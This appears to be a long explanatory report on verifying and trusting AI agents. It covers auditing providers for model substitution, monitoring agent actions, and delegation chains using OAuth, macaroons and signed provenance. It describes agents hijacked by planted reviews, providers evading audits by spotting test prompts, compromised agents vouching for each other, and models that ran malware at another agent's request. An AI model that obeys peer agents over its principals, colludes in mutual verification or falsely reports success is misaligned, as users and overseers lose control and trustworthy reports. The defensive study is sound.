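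Many agents send their prompts to a model provider and receive only text in return. The customer can't measure the provider's machines, so a provider could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could substitute a smaller model from the same family or a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less precision. The provider might also use the substitute for only some requests, which is harder to detect.

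Attestation could settle the matter if the provider offered it. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a graphics processor with a built-in TEE. Throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. Commercial providers serve many customers at once, so the 3% figure is the relevant one, and performance is probably not the main obstacle. Providers would have to adopt the hardware and publish enough about their software for customers to know which measurement to expect.

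There is evidence that some sellers substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models.

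In 11 of the 24 tests, the answers most resembled those of a different model. At two services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of tests and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-positive rate, one false positive in 24 tests would be unsurprising, but 11 would be very unlikely.

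Some of the 11 are still doubtful. In four of them, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap, so the method may have confused closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it. They also chose unofficial services, which are a poor guide to how often mainstream providers cheat.

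A service can pass a fingerprint test and still perform poorly. All three services passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

### Catching a substitute from its text

Simple comparisons of text don't catch careful cheating. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their quantised copies, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A customer with a copy of the same model can't rerun the prompt and compare the words either. Even with random sampling turned off, none of the 100 answers Cai and colleagues requested matched exactly between their own machines and commercial services, probably because the hardware and software differed.

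A dishonest provider could also evade an audit by recognising specially constructed questions and sending those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. An auditor does better with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses such prompts and looks for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the provider's answer. The less probable a token is, the higher its surprisal, s, the negative logarithm of that probability. The method compares this with the expected surprisal, H, and the variance, σ², at the same point, and gives the whole answer a score:

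z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Genuine answers should score near zero, and answers from another model often score much higher. However, honest providers also use different settings, for example to make answers more varied or less repetitive, and these shift the whole batch's scores together. The method therefore adjusts its assumed temperature, which controls how random the answers are, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the batch if there are more than honest settings would produce.

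The researchers tested this on 26 apparently honest commercial endpoints, where at most 6.9% of audits gave a false alarm. They also tested mixtures in which 10% of the answers came from a substitute. With 200 requests per audit, the method detected at least 69% of these mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Two earlier tests, including the rank-based one from 2025, detected none of the 10% mixtures with short answers after the researchers set the tests' thresholds to allow the same range of honest settings.

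The new method detected no 10% mixtures, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with its default settings. When another company served the same older release, the method detected 69% with 200 requests. A provider that substitutes an older release could therefore go undetected, depending on how it configures that model.

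The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how sparingly the provider cheats. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for it. If the provider diverts a proportion ε of requests, and each diverted answer gives itself away with probability q, then catching at least one with probability 1 − δ takes about

n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With ε at 10%, q at 20% and a target of 95%, that is 150 requests. If the provider diverts only 1%, it is 1,500. The paper applies the formula to quantised copies and finds that q depends on both the model and the questions, so an auditor can't assume one value for every case.

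API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used to check closed models such as Claude and GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for resellers of closed models that compares their answters with those of a reference endpoint. The reference would normally be the developer's own service. The test can catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that quietly changes the model behind its own service, because the reference would change too.

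### Proving the computation instead of the machine

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. A provider could publish a commitment to its model's weights, a short string that fixes them without disclosing them. It would send each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt. The customer would not have to trust a chip manufacturer, and stealing an attestation key would not help the provider cheat.

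The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. Cai and colleagues describe "substantial overhead" for large language models, and Jin and colleagues call the technique prohibitive compared with TEEs. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one hotel booking and would need a proof for each call. For now, proofs of inference look more plausible for small models or occasional high-stakes answers than for everyday agents.

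Proofs of a model's output also leave the rest of the agent unproved. A correct proof could show that a particular model recommended a hotel, but the surrounding software might ignore the recommendation and book another. A proof can also cover that software, for example by showing that it never sends card details to an unapproved address. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that such a proof is about a file and doesn't show that the agent at the other end is running it. A relying party would still need something like a TEE to establish that.

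### Checking what the agent does

An agent hijacked by a planted review still runs the approved code, so checking its actions is more likely to catch the hijacking than checking its code. Li, Niu and colleagues built such a check, AEGIS, for agents on shared scientific computers (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). They call this "behavioural attestation", though it verifies the agent's conduct rather than a hash of its software.

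Before an agent starts, AEGIS receives a list of limits based on the agent's task, covering which files it may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on each machine then records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a limit, the system can slow it down, withdraw its access or stop it. AEGIS also compares agents with one another and raises an alert if one writes to a shared file that another soon reads, since two hijacked agents could pass stolen data this way.

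AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues built, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tested. In a separate comparison, the limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and the system needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the rest. Attackers can change their wording to avoid known patterns, so 75% is probably the better guide to how many new attacks the system would catch. Because the monitor reports actions after the agent has taken them, a short message with one customer's card number might be sent before the system reacts.

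In the Lisbon trip, a limit on which addresses the agent can contact would catch a planted instruction to send the traveller's card details to a stranger, but not a booking for the wrong dates, because the agent would contact only approved services to make it. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) raise the related problem that a series of authorised steps can add up to a result nobody approved.

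A signed record of actions could help people investigate such cases, but the agent's owner usually controls the software that writes it. Sokolov compares such a record to a logbook that a ship's or aircraft's crew writes about itself, and proposes attaching hardware evidence to each entry. In Nguyen and Husain's system, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the hash in the next one. In their test, the system detected every such change but not the deletion of the most recent entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

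AEGIS operates in an easier setting than a relying party on the open web, because the people who run the computing centre also control the monitor. The travel company would have to rely on a monitor on the hotel's machine, and would need remote attestation to know that the hotel had not modified it.

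## How is authority passed down a chain of delegation?

Remote attestation can show the payment service exactly which program the hotel's agent runs, but not whether anyone allowed that agent to charge the employer. That permission has to start with the employee or her company and pass through the assistant and the travel company's agent to the hotel's agent. This sequence, from the principal to the agent that finally acts, is a delegation chain.

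### Borrowing a password or carrying a permission

The quickest way for the employee to give her assistant authority is to give it her password. The assistant can then log in to the travel company's site as her and do everything she can, including cancelling next month's flights. This is called impersonation. Under delegation, the assistant has its own credential, which identifies both the assistant and the person it acts for and limits what it may do.

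NIST warns that shared passwords create gaps in accountability. If the site's records show only that the employee booked a room, neither she nor the company can prove whether she or the assistant did it. Impersonation can also begin in the middle of a task. An agent could ask its user for a password through elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from users, despite the protocol's warning against this.

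Delegation already has a technical basis in OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read a user's calendar. An OAuth server gives the app a token with limited permissions, so the app never sees the password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can swap one token for another, including when it acts for somebody else. In the Lisbon trip, the exchange could go like this:

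1. The employee logs in, and her company's authorisation server issues a token for her.
2. The assistant sends the server this token and a credential of its own, and names the service it wants to use.
3. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token that names both the employee and the assistant.
4. The travel company's agent exchanges that token for another in the same way, and the server adds the agent's name.

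The last token might look like this in simplified form:

```
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "employee-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-company-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "pay-for-hotel",
  "exp": "2 March, 20:00"
}
```

The main "sub" (subject) field identifies the person the work is done for. The "act" (actor) field identifies the current agent, and the "act" inside it identifies the previous one. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permission and the expiry time.

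Under the standard, a service bases its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The payment service therefore doesn't check whether the assistant was allowed to hire the travel company, and relies on the employer's server to have done so. The standard also permits tokens without an "act" field, which amount to impersonation. Some products, such as version 1.70 of the login software FusionAuth, now offer the exchange for agents, but a buyer still has to find out which kind of token a product issues.

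### A permission that the user signs

In token exchange, the relying party has the server's word that the employee agreed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed having the user sign the permission herself. Their design, from January 2025, builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. The company that runs the login already issues an ID token with information about the user. The proposal adds two more tokens:

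- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token authorises that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can reuse it for a different agent. It also gives an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and can include an address where services report what the agent did.

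The description of the agent's limitations would help a service decide what to hand over. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that retrieves a patient's records for a doctor but cannot process a specialist's video assessment. If the portal received a description of this limitation, it could request that a person review the video.

Writing the permission itself is harder. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can keep a folder read-only, but it can't easily determine whether an action is part of drafting a report. South and colleagues recommend strict resource limits as the foundation, with a language model translating the user's plain-English instructions into rules that the user reviews before they take effect. But a user may miss a subtle error in a long policy,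 and a planted instruction could cause the model to write a policy that is too permissive.

The same method can extend to a second agent. In one example, a project management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a more precise version of that authorisation, such as read-only access to two columns of a table of transactions, and either Alice or the user approves it. Without this approval, Bob would be interpreting the limits on its own work.

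A signed permission could also settle legal arguments about who is responsible. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission, even if the agent didn't. Courts have not yet established how this applies to AI agents. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to judge by appearances. Presumably, a hotel that ignored a spending limit it could have checked would also have a weaker case.

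### Each delegate gets less

A chain is only as safe as the rule that governs how permissions grow or shrink along it. The usual rule is attenuation, under which no delegate receives more authority than its delegator has. If A₀ is the set of actions open to the principal and Aₖ is the set open to the k-th delegate, then for every link

Aₖ ⊆ Aₖ₋₁

The last agent can therefore do only what every earlier party could have authorised. Attenuation limits what a hired agent may do, but it doesn't show that the agent is as reliable as the one that hired it.

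In the Lisbon trip, suppose the travel company's agent lets the hotel's agent collect the price directly from the payment service. The permissions could narrow like this:

| Link | Spending limit | Purchase | Nights | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer to assistant | €900 | Any travel for the conference | 9 to 13 March | 6 March, 18:00 |
| Assistant to travel company's agent | €500 | A hotel in Lisbon | 10 and 11 March | 2 March, 20:00 |
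| Travel company's agent to hotel's agent | €420 | A room at this hotel | 10 and 11 March | 2 March, 19:15 |

The payment service takes the strictest value in each column. If the hotel's agent tries to charge €460, the payment service refuses, even though the travel company's agent could have approved that amount. It also refuses a charge of €400 at 19:30, because the hotel's permission has expired.

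The travel company's agent might try to break the rule by granting the hotel's agent €600. If the employer's server issues every token, it can refuse to issue this one. If agents write their own grants, the payment service finds the excess when it compares the links, and either rejects the chain or treats the limit as €500.

A charge of €400 for the wrong nights is harder to stop. The payment service can refuse it only if the charge includes the dates, and an ordinary card payment may contain just the amount and the hotel's name. Each restriction must go to a party that can check it. South and colleagues note that when enforcement depends on an outside party, that party's reliability becomes a critical weakness.

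Attenuation by itself also doesn't limit total spending. The travel company's agent could give two hotels permission to charge €420 each. Each grant is smaller than the agent's own €500, but together the hotels could collect €840. To prevent this, the payment service has to count everything spent under the assistant's grant and refuse any charge that would take the total above €500.

Counting can fail if two requests arrive at once and both are checked against the same unspent balance. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, describes a system that reserves the money before it authorises a payment. Only €80 is then available to the second request.

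### Adding restrictions without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a server to be online at every step, and the employer's server may not recognise the hotel's agent. A capability token avoids this by granting a permission to whoever holds it. Some designs let the holder add restrictions before passing the token on.

Macaroons, which Google researchers and their academic colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash called HMAC. The formula mixes a secret key with a message, and only someone with the key can compute the result. Suppose the payment service issues the employer a macaroon for its account. The service keeps a secret key K and computes a first signature from the token's identifier:

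s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "at most €900", the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)

Each holder passes on the identifier, all the restrictions and only the newest signature. The hotel's agent receives s₃. It would need s₂ to remove the €420 limit in c₃, and it can't work out s₂ from s₃. The payment service knows K, so it can recompute all the signatures, compare the last one with s₃ and check the charge against every restriction.

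The travel company's agent can therefore narrow a permission in microseconds without contacting anyone, but it cannot widen one. A macaroon can also include a restriction that a different service must confirm, for example that the employer's travel office still approves the trip.

This simplicity has drawbacks. Only a party that knows K can verify a macaroon, which suits a payment service that checks its own tokens but not a hotel that wants to check someone else's. Biscuit, a later open-source design, uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, usable by anyone who holds it, unless one of its restrictions ties it to a private key. The signatures don't show who added each restriction, so a macaroon is a poor record of which agents took part. It is also hard to cancel a token that agents have copied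 and passed on offline.

The idea is older than macaroons. In 1996 Matt Blaze, Joan Feigenbaum and Jack Lacy coined the term "trust management" for the problem of deciding whether a set of signed credentials justifies a request. SPKI and KeyNote, two systems from the late 1990s, grant permissions directly to cryptographic keys, so the verifier doesn't need to know whose keys they are.

An SPKI certificate has five parts: the issuer's key, the recipient's key, the permission, the dates of validity and a yes-or-no field for whether the recipient may delegate further. Two certificates combine into one if the recipient of the first issued the second and the first allows further delegation. The combined certificate contains only the permissions and dates common to both, which enforces attenuation: no one can pass on more authority than they received. KeyNote lets each party write conditions as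 small logical expressions, and a program checks the requested action against the local policy and the signed credentials.

The assistant could hire the travel company's agent and use the yes-or-no field to forbid it from passing the permission on. The travel company's agent would then have to be the one to pay the hotel.

### When an agent uses the wrong authority

An agent that works for many people has more authority than any one of them. In 1988, Norm Hardy described the danger using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the file with the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the file, even though the user had no right to change it. Hardy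 called such a program a confused deputy.

The travel company's agent could make the same mistake. Its work requires access to every customer's bookings. If the hotel's agent asks for "the booking for Friday's guest" but gives another traveller's reference number, the travel company's agent may use its own permissions to look up that traveller's booking and send the details.

Capability systems address this by having the requester send the permission with the request. The hotel's agent would have to attach a token for the booking it wanted, and the travel company's database would check that token instead of the agent's general access. If a token has both "sub" and "act" fields, the database can similarly require both the employee and the agent to have access to the record. Ordinary software around the model should choose the token for each request, because a planted instruction can influence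 the model's choice.

Even if the travel company's agent has the right token, a planted guest review could lead it to book a worse room in the same hotel for €419, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

The same is true of an honest mistake. The employee wanted a cancellable room near the conference, but the limits passed to the agent covered only a budget, a city and two dates. The agent could book a non-refundable room on the far side of Lisbon without exceeding those limits.

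### Consent to one exact payment

A mandate for a single purchase leaves the agent less room to misread its principal. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, the merchant signs a description of the cart and its price, and the customer then signs the same description. If a hotel later raises the price or changes the room, the booking no longer matches the signed mandate.

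The protocol has a different kind of mandate for purchases made while the customer is away. The customer signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent again has to decide which hotel meets them. This makes the mandate much closer to the permissions in the delegation chain.

ChainIT's system applies exact consent to payments more generally. It puts the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency, fees and other details into a fixed format and hashes them, and a person approves that hash. The system then issues a short-lived credential for that payment. An agent can't use the credential twice or send the money to a different account.

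Even before companies used agents, what a person approved could differ from what was carried out. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of two managers who approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank receives. A hash prevents this only if the approval screen displays the same data that the software hashes. The approval also covers only the details in the hash. If the hash of a hotel booking includes the hotel and the price but not the cancellation terms, the hotel can change those terms without invalidating the approval.

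Asking for exact consent every time would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured among its testers. ChainIT's design therefore lets an agent pay without asking within set bounds, but requires a person to approve anything outside them, such as a new payee or a higher amount. This suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month. An assistant that looks for hotels on the open web would have to ask on almost every trip, because the payee would be new.

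### Who sent this confirmation, and who ordered it?

Suppose the employee arrives in Lisbon with a confirmation, but the hotel has no room for her. An investigator would want to know which company's agent sent the confirmation and whether the travel company had hired that agent for the job. Liu and Yu (2026) argue in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that existing credentials can leave both questions unanswered.

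The first gap is a lack of output binding. A credential issued at 18:00 shows what the hotel's agent was allowed to do, but nothing connects it to the text the agent sent at 18:40. The second gap is a lack of proof that the parent, the agent that delegates the work, consented to each link. In many designs, only the child, the agent that receives the work, signs the record naming its parent. Someone who stole the hotel's signing key could therefore write a record naming the travel company's agent as the parent of a job it never ordered. A permission the travel company had signed earlier would show that it once hired the hotel's agent, but not that this confirmation came from that job.

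To close the first gap, Liu and Yu have the company that hosts an agent sign a hash of every output before releasing it. The hosting software holds the signing key, and the agent never has access to it. The record also contains an expiry time, a random number that exposes replays, and its position in the chain, so that nobody can leave out a link undetected.

For the second gap, both companies sign the link. The software combines a hash of the parent's record with the child's record, including the hash of its output, in a fixed format:

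τ = Format(purpose, Hash(parent record), child record)

The parent's company and the child's company each sign τ, and a verifier rejects a link between two companies unless both signatures are valid. The table compares this with a chain in which only the child signs.

| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker attempts | Only the child signs | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child's | Name a parent that never agreed | Accepted | Rejected |
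| The parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after the child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's | Rewrite that company's own later records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both companies' | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted |

Liu and Yu tested their verifiers on 27,000 altered chains, with links inserted, removed or moved, and the verifiers accepted none. They point out that this result shows the software follows its own rules but is not an estimate of how often real attackers would fail.

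They also ran a small working system on one computer. A parent agent found a child agent through A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The child called an MCP tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the answer. All 30 tasks with double signatures passed verification. A forged link signed only with the child's key passed under the single-signature design but failed under the double-signature design.

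| | No evidence | Only the child signs | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 771 ms | 826 ms | 813 ms |
| Size of the evidence | None | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |

The double-signature design does more work than the single-signature one, so its lower average time is probably noise. The direct timings are more useful. Creating the evidence took about 12 milliseconds and checking it took about 17, while the model took 681 to write its answer. In a separate test on three Amazon servers in different data-centre zones, without a language model or encrypted connections, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5. All 1,000 chains in that test passed. The system rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key, and it stopped when the parent refused to sign.

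Speed is therefore unlikely to prevent adoption, but the need for the parent's company to be online might. The company has to sign each link, and the delegation fails if it doesn't respond. In the working system, the parent signed after the model had produced its text, so its signature couldn't have prevented a harmful action the child had already taken. Liu and Yu present the scheme as a source of evidence for investigations, and it doesn't check whether each delegate's permissions were narrower than the previous delegate's.

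The scheme also assumes a closed list of companies. If attackers can register themselves, the verifier can't distinguish them from legitimate participants. The travel company and its regular partners could keep such a list, but someone would first have to add any new hotel that an agent found on the web.

### The standards after November 2026

Much of this work depends on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, but it has no formal standing unless a working group adopts it. An adopted draft may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, and it may never become one.

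Token exchange is already on the standards track, but the "act" field needs more work. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that no specification defines a consistent way to use the field across different kinds of token. There is also no agreed way to record what kind of entity each actor is, so a service that receives a chain from another company may not know whether "assistant" is a person, an AI agent or an ordinary program. Transaction Tokens, another unfinished specification, would pass details of the original authorisation along a chain of calls. NIST describes this as a way to help narrow authority at each step.

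*OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a proposal to address stolen tokens by making programs sign their web requests with a key tied to the token. The OAuth working group discussed it at a meeting on 14 September. OAuth already has one method of this kind, DPoP, but the proposal would use HTTP Message Signatures, the technique behind Web Bot Auth.

The IETF met in San Francisco in November, and several groups discussed AI agents. Heather Flanagan, a consultant on identity standards, compares three of the proposals in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). Two of them were developed independently but share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, wrote one, which is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth.

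The third, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), is in the IETF's working group on identities for running software. An early version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols, so companies could use software they already have. They would still need to agree on details such as the meaning of "act".

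*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft written partly by engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI, would let an agent on a large platform obtain tokens from another company without an administrator having to set up each agent. The other company would configure its trust in the platform once. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf and leaves acting for a user to other specifications. It could let the hotel recognise the travel company's agent, but it would not give that agent the employee's permission to book.

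Work on the records that investigators would need is at an earlier stage. The San Francisco meeting included a session called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. The IETF's agenda lists it as a preliminary session rather than a working group meeting and rules out presentations of draft solutions. Half an hour went to open discussion of the scope and charter. The agenda also included privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

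### What a full chain gives away

The evidence that helps an investigator reconstruct a booking can also help a company track the person who made it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that an agent's instructions can reveal more than a browsing history. An airline might learn from visits to its website that somebody looked at flights, but an agent's request could reveal that the traveller has a particular medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount and is going to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

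No single service needs all of this. The danger is that services could use identifiers in the chain to combine their records, much as advertisers do with records from different websites. Flanagan adds that a service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without identifying who gave it.

A chain can also harm the principal's bargaining position. Anyone who holds a macaroon token can normally read its restrictions, so the hotel's agent would see that the employer allowed €900 and the assistant €500. A hotel that had planned to ask for €380 would have good reason to ask for more. Even if the token contained only the last limit, the hotel would learn from it that it can charge €420.

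Fresh tokens at every step would hide the earlier limits from the hotel, but the server issuing them would see every exchange. South and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this problem, because a login company such as Google could track a user's agents across services. One partial remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same person. Another is to use credentials that let the holder disclose only selected facts, such as that the payer is authorised, without contacting the login company each time.

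Pseudonyms make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what an agent does, and accountability is one of the main reasons for identifying agents. In the Lisbon trip, the employer could keep the record that connects the pseudonym to the employee and disclose it only in a dispute. The hotel would know that a company was responsible for the booking and wouldn't need the traveller's name until she checked in. A person with a personal agent has no employer to keep the record. If the company that runs the agent kept it instead, that company would know every hotel, clinic and recruiter the agent had contacted for her.

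## Does trust in one agent extend to the agents it hires or recommends?

A delegation chain can pass the employer's permission to the hotel's agent. The payment service only has to check that each grant is no wider than the one before, without judging the agents themselves. Reliability doesn't pass along the chain this way. The travel company's agent can give the hotel's agent part of its spending limit, but its skill at reading cancellation terms doesn't make the hotel's agent any better at reading them.

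The assistant therefore needs separate evidence about a hotel's agent it has never dealt with. The travel company's decision to hire that agent is some evidence, but its strength depends on how well the travel company's agent chooses other agents, which is a different ability from booking rooms.

### Doing the work and judging who can do it

Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, explain trust transitivity with an example in which Alice trusts Claire because Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Claire. People reason this way when they ask a friend to recommend a plumber. But Alice may trust Bob as a plumber without knowing whether he is good at recommending electricians.

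Subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's method for calculating with uncertain opinions, distinguishes functional trust from referral trust. Functional trust is an opinion about an agent's ability to do a particular job, while referral trust is an opinion about its ability to recommend others. According to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a chain of trust is valid only if the last link is functional trust and all the earlier links are referral trust. In the Lisbon trip, a long record of well-booked flights doesn't justify the referral trust the assistant needs in the travel company's agent, or the functional trust that agent needs in the hotel's agent.

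Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar distinction to permissions. An agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They suggest limiting which permissions such an agent can pass on and having an outside verifier approve its choice of delegate.

Subjective logic also has a rule for how much a recommendation is worth. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the assistant's opinion of the travel company's agent as a recommender is (b₁, d₁, u₁), and that agent's opinion of the hotel's agent is (b₂, d₂, u₂). The assistant's own opinion of the hotel's agent is then

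belief = b₁b₂, disbelief = b₁d₂, uncertainty = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

If belief, disbelief and uncertainty are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the recommender and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for the hotel's agent, the result is (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). Adding a second recommender of the same quality to the chain would reduce belief to 0.58 and raise uncertainty to 0.39. Disbelief stays low because the rule treats praise from a poor judge as uninformative rather than suspicious. This is too generous to a travel company that recommends whichever hotel pays the highest commission, since its recommendation may be evidence against the hotel.

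Two recommendations can also amount to one piece of evidence. If two travel sites endorse the hotel's agent because both relied on the same review, an assistant that works out each site's opinion separately and then combines them will count the review twice. If the sites relied on each other instead, there may be no evidence behind either endorsement.

### Five links at 95%

If every agent in a chain has to succeed and their failures are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of their success rates. If each agent succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of five succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a chain of ten about 60%. For a chain of five to succeed 95% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

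Checking each agent's work makes the chain much more reliable. If someone catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes each agent makes, each agent's failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the chain of five succeeds about 95% of the time.

Agents that run the same model tend to fail on the same jobs, so multiplying their success rates underestimates the chain's reliability. For five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying gives 77%. The chain would succeed 95% of the time if all five failed on exactly the same jobs, and 75% of the time if no two ever failed on the same job, so 77% is close to the worst case.

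Shared failures do their damage when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose a worker and a checker are each wrong about 5% of jobs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, and p is the error rate, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ at 0.68, that is about 3.5%, or 14 times as often.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the 0.68 correlation between runs of the same model on forecasting questions, averaged over four model families. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

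Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are probably inflated, because the study measured error as the difference between forecast and outcome, and a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. Multiple-choice questions are a better test, since models can be wrong in different ways. On one such dataset, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. A travel company that picks the two most accurate models as worker and checker may therefore get a pair that makes unusually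 similar mistakes.

### Monitoring an agent through its employer

When A hires B and B hires C, A often can't monitor C itself. It has no contract with C, their monitoring software may be incompatible, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A monitor B's ability to monitor C:

1. B watches C's work and writes a short report, for example that a subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87.
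2. B signs the report and sends it to A with its own next update.
3. At the end, A checks the work that B did itself, and then checks the signed evidence that B verified C's part.
4. A third party certifies B's monitoring process, which gives A a reason to believe the reports.

Liability follows the contracts, so if C's mistake costs A money, A claims it from B, and B claims it from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues also suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for new authority.

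The scheme replaces functional trust in C with referral trust in B. This is a sensible division of labour, and companies already treat their subcontractors' suppliers in much the same way. But nobody has tested the design, and several of its assumptions are doubtful.

B must be able to tell good work from bad. A quality score of 0.87 for a hotel booking means little if B can't tell whether the room is cancellable. The certificate would be useful evidence only if the examiner had given B deliberately faulty examples of the kind of work C does and counted how many B caught.

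B also has to be honest. Its signature proves who wrote the report but not that the report is true. B chose C, answers for C's failures and probably gets paid on completion, so it has reasons to report success even if C failed. A could deter false reports by rechecking some jobs itself. If it rechecked a random 5% of jobs, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 false reports. But A would need to see C's work, which B may have wanted to keep private.

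An attacker who controls two agents can make their reports about each other worthless. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes two compromised agents that verify each other, so the user sees a tick and a claim of independent audit. It also warns about agents that choose among others by their stated confidence, preferring one that reports 95% to one that reports 70%, because any agent can state a high number.

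Reports of failure can also get lost on the way back up the chain. In a chain of five agents, news of a failure by the last agent must pass through the three agents in between to reach the first. If each of those three notices and passes on 95% of failures, the first agent learns of about 86% of them.

### What models do when another agent asks

An agent that accepts instructions from its peers too easily weakens any delegation chain it is part of. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested 18 models in July 2025, and all of them ran malware when another agent asked them to. Some had refused the same command when it came directly from a user or from a planted document.

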